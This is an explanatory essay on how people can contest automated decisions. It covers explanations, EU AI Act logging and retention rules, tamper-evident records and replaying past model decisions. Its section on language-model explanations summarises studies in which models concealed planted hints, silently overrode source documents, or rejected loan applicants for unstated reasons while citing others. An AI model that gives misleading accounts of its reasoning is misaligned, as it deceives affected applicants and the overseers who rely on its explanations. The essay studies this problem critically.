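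- **Overlooked evidence.** A student whom software accuses of cheating may have dated drafts that the software never considered.

The duplicate employer record is a clear case of incorrect data. A payslip proves the true income, and the score falls from 0.71 to 0.41. Comparing models would not have helped, because the 30% figure depends on accurate data, and a hundred models given the same false income may all produce the same result.

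The negative theorems are narrower than the paper's title suggests. They cover an explanation combined with general expectations, such as that similar people should get similar decisions. The claimant also knows a specific fact, that they earned €900 in March. When they read that an income mismatch added 0.30, they can see at once that the office has the wrong figure. The explanation does not prove the error, but they know from it which document to look for.

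Huang and Grote say that information meets a "triggering standard" if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that someone should review the decision, and an "overturn standard" if it is enough to reverse the decision. The sentence about the income mismatch, together with the claimant's word, meets the triggering standard, and the payslip and recalculated score meet the overturn standard. Huang and Grote define contestability by the triggering standard, while Freiesleben and colleagues mostly have the overturn standard in mind, so the two papers conflict less than they might seem to.

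The distinction also fits *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court suggested that a counterfactual could be enough to explain a decision, but that does not mean a person could win a case with one.

### The best case for counterfactuals

Huang and Grote are themselves sceptical about counterfactuals where the data are wrong. They imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has an incorrect debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual would help her if it gave the ratio she needed to stay below and she could work out that she was already below it. But data errors are more or less random, and she might instead receive a counterfactual about her savings. It is simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct, and the same is true for the welfare office.

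Counterfactuals are much stronger evidence of discrimination, which can occur even when every record is accurate. Suppose a company rejects Kenji, and the smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience. Suppose the company would also have hired him if he were white and everything else were the same. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on this second counterfactual even though it is not the smallest change. This seems right, and it means that the optimisation above searches for the wrong thing. It was designed to find the easiest way to get a better result next time, but a person who contests a decision wants to know whether something illegitimate affected it.

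They propose letting the claimant choose the changes and test several. The claimant could ask what would have happened without the move (0.56), with the form on time (0.65, still suspended) and with an income of €900 (0.41). These three queries would show that the income figure matters and that the late form does not. The office would also no longer have the power to select the explanation. Stewart (2026) proposes a similar right to test a system with modified inputs in *Beyond Explanation*.

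This approach has drawbacks. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, from seven with three factors to 1,023 with ten, and some problems appear only when several factors change together. A hiring model might reject a candidate it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of the candidate's own race. Unlimited queries could also let outsiders copy the model or extract personal data from it, and in the benefit case they could help fraudsters stay below 0.65. Limiting queries makes it more important to choose them well, which many people cannot do alone. Huang and Grote therefore suggest caseworkers who know the system and can advise on what to test. With caseworkers involved, counterfactual explanations would no longer be automatic and inexpensive, which is what made them popular.

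### Explanations written by language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also assess applications, and they readily give reasons in fluent prose. Many write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. An office could paste that text into a decision letter, but it should do so only if the text is faithful, meaning it describes what actually produced the answer.

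Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a position paper from November, set out four conditions for this:

- The stated steps matter, so that changing them can change the answer.
- The answer actually depends on the steps, rather than on something else that the text then rationalises.
- The text includes every critical cause.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

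Barez and colleagues say that if a model took a shortcut it did not mention, its written explanation can still be useful once someone has checked it, but they call the explanation "actively misleading" if it gives a decision process that was not the real one. Much of their evidence comes from tests in which researchers plant a hint, such as "the answer is C", and see whether a model that follows the hint admits it. In a 2025 study they cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also note other researchers' warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem.

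A planted hint is artificial, and models may behave differently when they ignore instructions for their own reasons. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) examined how three models reasoned about source documents they were supposed to represent faithfully. In 65.1% of cases, Claude dismissed the source as misinformation in its reasoning and then departed from it. When GPT-4o failed, it typically discussed the document's structure without ever mentioning that it was overriding the content. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful of the three. If a benefits assistant dropped a rule the way Claude did, the file would contain a plausible-looking justification, and if it did so the way GPT-4o did, the file would contain no trace of the departure.

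Task difficulty also affects whether the reasoning is faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer, but could be "performative" when the model had already reached an answer and kept writing. A yes-or-no decision on a short application is probably closer to the second case, though none of these studies tested benefit claims.

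#### Reasons that leave out what mattered

The experiment most relevant to a remedy is in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had seven models from 2025 decide on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Another language model suggested attributes that might influence the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers counted how often the decision changed in each direction and corrected for the large number of tests. They reported an attribute as an unstated influence only if its effect was statistically significant and the model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

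In the loan task, factors that the models did not mention influenced the decisions of all seven. Gemma 3 27B approved applications 4.8 percentage points more often when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points more often when its tone was formal. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured applicants from minority religions by 3.7 points, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, only a sentence about religious affiliation differed. The model rejected one applicant, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio.

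A rejected applicant who received that reasoning would spend their appeal arguing about debt.

The method caught 85% of the hidden biases the researchers planted to test it. But the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended attribute, and the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate attributes for that reason. They also collected only one answer per version, so any single changed decision could be due to chance. The results are therefore good evidence about a model's pattern of decisions, but weaker evidence about why it rejected one person.

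#### Asking the model for a counterfactual

An office could instead ask the model what change to the input would have changed its decision. The answer is easy to check by making that change and running the model again. Kalyvas and colleagues did this in September 2026 with ten open-weight models, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model classified a text, edited it just enough to change its own classification, and then classified the edited version. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence first, the edits became smaller and closer to what human readers considered important, but they changed the classification less often. This should worry anyone who designs decision letters, because the explanations looked better but were less accurate.

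Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, had seven models predict income from simple tables of data such as age and education. They ran every possible combination, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each prediction. When they asked for any counterfactual, meaning any change that would alter the prediction, 97% of the models' answers on the income task worked, but many of the changes were much larger than necessary. When they asked for the smallest change, only 36% worked. Across all three tasks, the models found the true minimum 15% of the time on average. A rejected applicant who followed such advice could raise their income by the stated amount and be rejected again.

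#### Testing instead of asking

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that investigates a model's behaviour by editing its input and sampling new answers. In one case, misleading parameter names caused Gemma 3 27B to misdescribe what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 answers. After the system renamed the two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Such an investigation cost about one or two dollars.

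Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI system predict the effect of such edits any better than it could from the conversation alone. When models were trained to explain their own behaviour, their explanations helped weaker systems predict what the models would do, but misled stronger ones with confident details that were often wrong.

An office that uses a language model could borrow this approach. If the draft letter gives the income mismatch as the reason, staff can correct the income figure, run the case 30 times and see whether the suspensions stop. They can also vary things the letter does not mention, such as the claimant's name or the quality of their English. This is practical for a contested decision, provided the office still has the original input and the same model. Without such a test, the office would find it hard to maintain that the letter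 describes the principles "actually applied", as EU data protection law requires.

### Which reasons each method can supply

The table's rows list the five items that adequate reasons should contain, and each cell shows how far a method can provide that item. The language model column assumes that nobody has tested the text.

| Item | Readable model | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Language model's own account |
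|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data used and their source | Inputs but not their source | Inputs and their influence, but not their source | Only the inputs it changes | May omit inputs that mattered |
| Rule or threshold | Yes, exactly | No, only each factor's share | Partly, as one example of a different result | Unreliable |
| Weight of the score in the decision | No | No | No | Unreliable |
| Human part | No | No | No | No |
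| What would count as an error | Partly, since it shows which corrections would matter | Partly, since it shows where to look first | Only if it changes the input that is wrong | Unreliable |

Most of the gaps concern facts outside the model. The office's data trail shows where the second €900 came from, and only a log can show whether a caseworker looked at the file before the payments stopped. An office with an opaque model can therefore still give the claimant much of what they need. It can print both income figures with their sources and rerun the case with the corrected figure, but not if it kept only the score.

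## What a decision record must contain and how long it must last

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *I v. Finland* (2008) bears most directly on missing records. A nurse had lost her case in the Finnish courts because a hospital had not kept the log she needed.

### The hospital that kept five entries

The nurse worked at the eye clinic of a Finnish public hospital from 1989 to 1994, while another clinic in the same hospital treated her for HIV. Early in 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew she had HIV. At that time, hospital staff could freely open the patient register, which contained diagnoses. After she told her doctor, the hospital allowed only the clinic that treated her to open her file and registered her under a false name.

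In November 1996, a patient asked the regional authority to find out who had read her hospital file. The hospital's system showed only the five most recent consultations, identified the working unit but not the person, and deleted these records once the file returned to the archive. The authority therefore could not tell whether an outsider had seen the file. It told the hospital that the system should record every consultation, and from March 1998 the hospital could identify each reader afterwards.

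This did not help the nurse, who sued the health authority in 2000 and lost because the Finnish courts found no firm evidence that anyone had read her file unlawfully. The Court of Appeal found her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks credible, but still rejected the claim and ordered her to pay over €5,200 in legal costs. She had also hired a private detective to look for evidence.

The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of Article 8, the right to private life. It held that the Finnish courts, by placing the burden of proof on the applicant, had overlooked the hospital's acknowledged failures in record-keeping. If the hospital had restricted access to her file or logged everyone who read it, the Court said, she would have been in "a less disadvantaged position" before those courts. The decisive point for the Court was that the hospital's records system violated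 Finland's Personal Files Act, which required the hospital to secure patient data against unlawful access.

She had also complained under Articles 6 and 13 that she had to prove something the hospital's defective system had made impossible to prove. The Court saw no need to examine this complaint, so it has not held that Article 13 requires a log. But it is reasonable to infer that a remedy does not work in practice if it depends on a fact that only the public body could have recorded but did not. The inference is weaker where no national law required the record, or where the person can prove the point another way. The benefit claimant can prove their wages with a payslip, but not that the office counted the wages twice or that nobody checked.

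### The record duties in the EU AI Act

Four provisions of the AI Act deal with records of high-risk systems:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 18** requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.
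- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period.
- **Article 26(6)** places the same duty on the deployer for the logs that the deployer controls.

All four follow the postponed timetable for high-risk systems, so they will not apply to benefit fraud scores before 2 December 2027, and systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Until then, an office in the EU has to rely on more general duties. The GDPR requires it to be able to show that it complies with data protection principles, but does not list what a record of a single decision should contain.

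The ten-year period covers only the documentation, which describes how the provider designed and tested the model and contains nothing about individual claimants. Eight years after a suspension, a judge could still read how the fraud model was supposed to work, but if six months counted as "appropriate", the office might have lawfully deleted the evidence of what the model did in the claimant's case more than seven years earlier.

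The wording about control leaves another gap. If the provider hosts the model and the welfare office receives only scores, the provider holds the scoring log and the office holds the payment log. Neither can reconstruct the suspension alone, so their contract has to specify who keeps which records and how to link them.

### A log designed for risk monitoring

Article 12 requires the log to cover events relevant to three purposes. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German association of electrical engineers, describes them as risk detection, post-market monitoring by the provider and operational oversight by the deployer. None of the three is to help an affected person challenge a decision.

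The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. These systems must log when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A person wrongly identified by a camera system will therefore have something close to a decision record, but the Act sets no such minimum for systems that assess benefit claims.

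A provider could read the duty narrowly. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2026 draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The fraud model would pass both checks. It ran in the approved version, scored the kind of person it was built to score and added the four numbers correctly, but the employer data contained a mistake.

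To challenge the suspension, the claimant needs several things that Article 12 does not name:

- the input values used for this person, and the source of each
- the output, the threshold and the versions in use at that moment
- the step that turned the output into a consequence
- what an official saw and did, and whether they could have decided otherwise
- the notice, the complaint and any correction
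- an identifier that connects all of these

The article could be read to require more. The Act's concept of risk includes risks to fundamental rights, and CEN's draft counts an interference with those rights as harm even if the person is unaware of it. A careful provider might therefore conclude that its logs must make wrongful suspensions traceable. But a provider that logs only for the three stated purposes has a good case that it has complied.

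In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh propose a broader record, based on how courts review officials' decisions by examining the process as well as the outcome. They want organisations to record how they commissioned, built and used a system, and how they investigated problems. In the benefit case, this would include who set the threshold at 0.65 and on what authority. If that official had no power to set it, the suspension might be unlawful even if the income on file was correct. They also warn that the information has to suit the person who will use it, because a decision can be as hard to contest with a complete record as with none.

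### Unfinished standards

Technical standards will largely determine what providers log. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, the Act presumes that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had been published, on providers' quality management. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the logging standard and its companion parts on transparency and human oversight as still under development.

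Two documents cover logging. The international document, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*), supplies the technical groundwork. CEN's draft, 18229-1, builds on it and ties it to the Act. Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the first had reached its final draft by June and the second had gone out for comment. CEN plans to publish its standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

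CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public draft of the international standard, makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. It mentions "user redress" once, in a list of possible objectives. Its example log entries are more useful to a complainant because they include input values, outputs and an official's override of the system. The draft also says that developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running. That is realistic, but people may discover what the log should have contained only after the system has wrongly treated them.

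CEN's draft has a stronger retention rule. If a situation identified by the provider could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last until someone can identify and attribute that harm. The rule's effect depends on how the provider classifies the harm. A provider might call the harm from a suspended benefit reversible because an office can repay the money, even though an eviction caused by the missing payments would be much harder to undo.

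The people who draft such clauses influence what claimants will find in their files years later. This gives practical importance to the request in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

### A record for the suspended benefit

The record below combines the reasons the claimant needs with the facts a reviewer would have to check. No statute or standard prescribes it, and its dates and reference numbers are invented.

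| Field | Sample entry | Question it answers in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | SUS-2026-04817 | Which decision is the complaint about? |
| Person | Code P-83K1, with the name in a separate file | Does the record belong to this claimant? |
| Times | Scored 4 May 2026, 02:14; payments stopped 4 May, 06:00 | What did the office know when it acted? |
| Inputs used | Declared income for March €900; recorded income €1,800; address changed 20 March; form three days late | Which facts did the office rely on? |
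| Source of each input | Two employer entries of €900 for March, same employer number, imported 9 and 16 April | Where did the wrong figure come from, and who must correct it? |
| Versions | Fraud model 3.2; data preparation program 1.8 | Did the office use the approved system? |
| Output and breakdown | 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.71 | What raised the score? |
| Threshold | 0.65, set 1 February 2026 by the head of benefits | Did someone with authority set it, and did it apply to everyone? |
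| Consequence | Payment program suspends automatically at 0.65 or above | Was the decision solely automated? |
| Legal basis | The provision that allows suspension for undeclared income | Did the office have the power to do this? |
| Human action | None before the suspension | Did anyone examine the case? |
| Notice | Letter version 12, sent 4 May to the previous address, returned 15 May | Has the time for an appeal started to run? |
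| Later events | Complaint 26 May; duplicate removed 2 June; new score 0.41; arrears paid 3 June | Did the office carry out the correction? |
| Retention | Deletion date suspended because of the complaint | Will the evidence survive until the case ends? |

The record has to contain the input values themselves. Many systems would store only a pointer to the employer database. If a clean-up later merged the two entries, a reviewer who followed the pointer would find a single entry of €900, and the score of 0.71 would look inexplicable.

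The decision record should also include both the raw data and the figures derived from them. The model received only a recorded income of €1,800, which the data preparation program had produced by adding two employer entries. Someone who has only the total cannot tell whether it includes a duplicate entry or income from a second job.

Later entries should not overwrite the first. The complaint, the correction and the new score should be added as further entries under the same identifier, so that the record shows both what the office believed on 4 May and what it knows now. Preserving the first entry also makes replay (running the past decision again) possible.

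If a caseworker had confirmed the suspension, the human action field would need their identity, the information on their screen, their choice and their reason. "Approved" alone shows only that someone clicked a button. Recording how long the caseworker spent on the file could reveal that they approved the suspension without properly reviewing it. But it also monitors the employee, so the office should tell staff about it and not use it to set speed targets.

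Most of these fields already exist somewhere in a benefit office, and joining them is routine engineering, except for the labels that show where each input came from.

A language-model agent needs a longer record because it works through a case in many steps and can search databases or use other programs. The office would have to keep the instructions, the documents the agent retrieved, and each request it sent to another program with the answer it received. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a chain from source data to effect "decision–action lineage", and include an entry for each handoff between agents. If one agent summarises the claimant's file and another decides from the summary, an omission in the summary can cause an error that the second agent's log alone would not reveal. The record should also include the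 agent's written reasoning, although this may not show why it decided as it did.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Once a complaint arrives, someone at the office might alter the record to make it look better, for instance by changing "none" under human action to "reviewed by officer 12". A hash chain can expose such a change.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and a sound hash function makes it infeasible to find other data with the same one. A hash chain includes each fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

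*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is the *i*-th record, *H* is the hash function, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Editing record 4,817 changes *h*₄₈₁₇, which changes *h*₄₈₁₈, and so on to the end of the chain.

The office could still edit the record and recalculate every later fingerprint in minutes on an ordinary computer. The chain therefore protects against tampering by the office only if an outsider holds a copy of a later fingerprint. The office could send the latest fingerprint to an audit institution every evening. Haber and Stornetta described linked time stamps of this kind in 1991, and the company they founded later printed its fingerprints in *The New York Times*, where it could not alter them.

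The simple chain makes lawful deletion awkward, because nobody can recalculate *hᵢ* once *rᵢ* is gone. An extra step solves this:

*dᵢ* = *H*(*sᵢ* ‖ *rᵢ*)  and  *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *dᵢ*)

The office combines each record *rᵢ* with a secret random number *sᵢ*, hashes the two into *dᵢ*, and chains only the *dᵢ*. When the retention period ends, it deletes *rᵢ* and *sᵢ* but keeps *dᵢ*, so an auditor can still check the rest of the chain. Benefit records are predictable, so without the random number somebody could guess the contents of a deleted record and test each guess against *dᵢ*.

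The office could also print *dᵢ* on the decision letter. If the office later produced the record and the random number in court, an expert could hash them and compare the result with the letter. The claimant could then show whether the record had changed since the letter was printed, without having to trust an auditor.

A chain of fingerprinted records cannot prove that an entry was true when the office wrote it. It would preserve a false income figure of €1,800, or a "reviewed" entry that the software logs whenever an officer opens a batch of 200 cases. It also cannot reveal decisions that were never recorded, so the office has to find those by comparing the number of records with the number of stopped payments. An outside copy of a fingerprint shows only that a record existed by a certain date, so an office that sends fingerprints out once a month has up to a month to rewrite recent entries.

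In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues proposed a related technique for the decision rule. The organisation publishes a fingerprint of the rule before using it and can later prove, even without revealing the rule, that it applied the same one to everybody. This could show that the claimant faced the same threshold as others, but not that the threshold was lawful or the data correct.

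Most offices should add missing fields to their records before they worry about tampering. Even without tampering, the hospital's log in *I v. Finland* kept too little information to show who had read the patient's file.

### Storage for a million decisions a year

Organisations sometimes object that records this detailed would be too expensive to store. The estimate below assumes one million decisions a year, four bytes per token (a word fragment that language models process), three copies of each record and a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

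| | Scoring model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and text | 200 inputs with sources, 50 bytes each: 10 KB | 40,000 tokens of instructions, retrieved text and answers: 160 KB |
| Breakdown of the score | 200 numbers with labels, 20 bytes each: 4 KB | None |
| Versions, human actions, notice and later events | 6 KB | 10 KB |
| Scanned documents | None | Three at 1 MB each: 3 MB |
| One decision | 20 KB | About 3.2 MB |
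| One million decisions, single copy | 20 GB | About 3.2 TB |
| Storing three copies for a year | About $14 | About $2,300 |

Even if the agent's records were ten times larger, storing them would cost about $23,000 a year, or just over two cents per decision. The scanned documents account for most of the volume, and the office probably keeps them anyway.

Logging the same text repeatedly can raise the storage figure. An agent that calls its model 30 times may send a growing transcript each time, averaging 20,000 tokens per call. Saving every call in full takes 2.4 MB per decision, while storing each piece of text once and recording the order takes 160 KB.

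Saving a large model's internal activity would take far more storage. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 two-byte numbers per layer produces about 1.3 MB for each token, or 51 GB for a 40,000-token decision and 51 petabytes for a million such decisions. At the same price, storing a single copy would cost about $12 million a year. No court or statute has required this, and an office that keeps the exact inputs and the model can usually recalculate the activity for the few cases that need it.

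The cost of storage is a poor reason to keep an incomplete decision record. The larger costs are the staff time needed to connect separate systems, securing the archive, and finding and redacting the file when someone complains.

### Six months and real time limits

Keeping logs for six months is enough for a claimant who receives a proper letter and appeals at once, but many legal routes stay open much longer.

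| Legal route | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Objection to a social benefit decision in Germany | One month from notification, or one year if the notice did not properly explain how to object |
| Human Rights Act claim against a UK public authority | One year, which a court can extend |
| Ordinary civil claim in Germany | Three years from the end of the year in which the person learned of the claim, with a ten-year limit for most claims |
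| Reopening an unlawful benefit decision in Germany | Arrears usually for up to four years |
| Claim for discrimination at work in France | Five years from its discovery |

The first row is particularly awkward because a defective notice extends the time to object, so the people an office informed worst are the most likely to complain after six months. A time limit that runs from discovery causes a similar problem, because a rejected job applicant may not learn for years that the hiring software disfavoured people of their age.

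The nurse in *I v. Finland* first suspected her colleagues early in 1992 and complained in November 1996. Even a log of every reader would not have helped her if the hospital had deleted it after six months.

The AI Act sets a minimum of six months, and the period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose. There is a good argument that for a system that stops people's income, an appropriate period must cover the normal time for challenging the decision, though no court has decided this. Lawmakers who had disputes in mind have chosen longer periods. US credit rules require lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to assess them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

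### The case for deleting

Keeping records for a long time can also harm people. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, and its principle of storage limitation bars organisations from keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Perhaps a few thousand people in a million will complain, but to help them the office would keep details of everybody's wages, addresses and family circumstances. Thieves could steal those details, and other departments could put them to new uses. The Dutch SyRI register of risk reports shows that the danger of reuse is real.

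Human rights law also limits storage. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights found that the blanket and indefinite retention of unconvicted people's fingerprints and DNA breached their right to private life. An office could not justify keeping every record for ever by citing the right to a remedy alone.

Keeping decision records and limiting data retention conflict less than they appear to, because letting people contest decisions is itself a legitimate purpose for keeping data. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. It is still unsettled how much data to keep, how long to keep it and who may use it.

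One solution is to reduce the record in stages. Under the German time limits, an office could keep the full record for fifteen months, which covers the one-year objection period and some delay in the post. It could then delete scanned documents and screen logs, and keep the inputs, sources, versions, score, human action and notice until the end of the fourth year. However, the office risks guessing wrong about what future disputes will concern. If it reduced the income data to the total of €1,800, it would delete the only evidence of the duplicate.

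Discrimination claims need records of favourable decisions too, because a person who alleges unequal treatment has to compare their case with others. The office could keep these records in a shorter form, without names.

### Holds, pseudonyms and restricted access

A legal hold stops the scheduled deletion of records that may be needed in a dispute. A complaint, a request for access to data or a letter from a regulator should trigger it automatically. The hold must also cover the provider's records and any backup copies, or the office may keep the identifier while the provider deletes the breakdown of the score.

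Article 18 of the GDPR, which is unrelated to Article 18 of the AI Act, also lets people require an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. During that time, the organisation may generally do little with the data except store them. This right is useful only if people know that the record exists and will soon be deleted, so the decision letter should give the deletion date.

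Some holds should cover people who have not complained. Once the office discovers that its import on 16 April duplicated employer entries, it should preserve the records of every decision that used the import. Otherwise, the records of other wrongly suspended claimants could be deleted while staff are still working out how many claimants were affected.

Pseudonymising records reduces the harm of a leak. The office replaces the claimant's name and benefit number with a code, and a separate unit keeps the list that links codes to claimants. The records are still personal data for the office, because it can restore the link. Even without the list, a thief might recognise someone from their wages, their employer and the date they moved. Encrypting each record with its own key adds protection and makes deletion more reliable, since destroying every copy of the key makes the record unreadable even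 in old backups.

Who can access a record should depend on why it is kept. Complaint handlers, reviewers and courts need to open individual files, but the fraud team should not be able to search four years of files for new suspects. According to VDE, the draft international standard would let outsiders receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and later deletion. The claimant's own access to the logs raises separate questions about evidence.

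The archive also needs an access log showing the name of each person who opens a record, the time and the reason. Without one, a claimant who suspects that an official has been reading their file would be unable to prove it, like the Finnish nurse.

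## Rerunning a past decision

The record of the suspended benefit contains four inputs and a score of 0.71, but it does not prove that the fraud model produces that score from those inputs. A reviewer can check this by replay, which means running the decision again from its record. Replaying it with the same inputs tests whether the recorded system produces the recorded output. The reviewer can also replace the recorded income of €1,800 with the true €900 to test whether the correct figure would have changed the outcome. Because this score is a sum of four numbers, both tests take a minute with a pocket calculator, giving 0.71 with the recorded income and 0.41 with the true one.

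If the first test gave 0.58 instead, the office may have used a different version from the one it logged, the model may have taken an input that nobody recorded, or somebody may have altered the file. A match confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the facts behind it were correct, since the model will produce 0.71 every time it runs on the duplicate employer record.

### What the office has to preserve

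A full decision record already holds the threshold and, for a language model, the instructions, the retrieved documents and the answers from other programs. But it only names the versions that the office used, and nobody can run a version number. For a replay, the office also needs:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training
- the code that prepares the data and the code that acts on the output, with the settings in force that day
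- the random seed, a starting number from which software generates its "random" choices
- the software environment, including library versions, number format and type of processor

The last item matters. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran a small language model in two common 16-bit number formats. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, but the two formats matched on only 41% of outputs.

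Keeping the weights is cheap. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 16 GB, which costs about $0.32 a month to store at $0.02 per gigabyte. One with 235 billion parameters costs about $9.40. The office can keep the weights of a model it built or downloaded, but most vendors of leading models don't provide them.

### Models that vendors withdraw

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says that customers get at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, and that requests to the model fail after retirement. The company announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. An office that had assessed a claim with that model the day before the announcement would have two months to rerun the assessment. A German claimant has a year to object if the written decision did not properly explain how, so the office may receive the objection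 after it can no longer run the model.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. It will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026. When a base model shuts down, customers also lose any versions they trained further on their own data. OpenAI also plans to end its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November, so an office that kept its instructions only there could lose them too. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity, but presumably at a price too high to justify for one benefit appeal.

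Google's practice is riskier for a replay, because a request for a withdrawn model may appear to succeed. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it was routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A reviewer who sent an old request again would get another model's answer and could mistake any difference from the original answer for an error in the record. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* lists the same rerouting for Gemini 4 Argon from 15 December, nine weeks after its release.

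The office therefore has to log which model version produced the answer, as well as the model name it requested. Researchers can overlook this too. In the main experiments of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the requests specified only the "latest" version, and the logs did not record which version was used.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, said this went further than anything he had seen at other AI labs. The promise covers storage but doesn't give customers or courts a right to have an old model run.

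Until vendors offer such a right, an office can run its tests early. When someone complains about a hosted model's decision, the legal hold on the record could also trigger test runs on both the recorded and the corrected inputs while the model still exists.

### Why the same input can produce a different answer

Even with the right model, a replay can fail because language models can give different outputs for the same input. A model writes one token at a time, choosing from candidates with different probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time.

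In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

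Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If the claimant had filed the form on time, the fraud score would have been exactly at the cut-off of 0.65. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.15 gives 0.65, and the payments stop, but 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.20 gives 0.6499999999999999, and they continue. Programmers can avoid this by counting in whole points, such as 65 out of 100.

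A language model makes billions of such additions for each token. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software picks the fastest way to split up the additions for that batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the claimant's result can depend on how many other people were using it at 02:14. Thinking Machines Lab found that the same batch gives the same result each time, so the usual explanation, that processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause of the variation.

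The differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they matter when two candidate tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token changes, the rest of the text can change too. The paper reports tests of four models on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Calculating with 32 bits instead of 16 removed almost all of the variation.

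Short decisions are more stable than long texts when rerun. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test in which five hosted "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of options, each received the same 50 requests twice. Four models made the same choice both times for every request, and the fifth did so for 96% of them. In the stability test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, about 3% of verdicts changed at least once over five passes, and all of those had probabilities near 50%. A language model that graded 82 items twice gave the same grade for only 71. People who lose a close case have good reason to complain, and close cases are the ones that change.

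### The price of repeatable output

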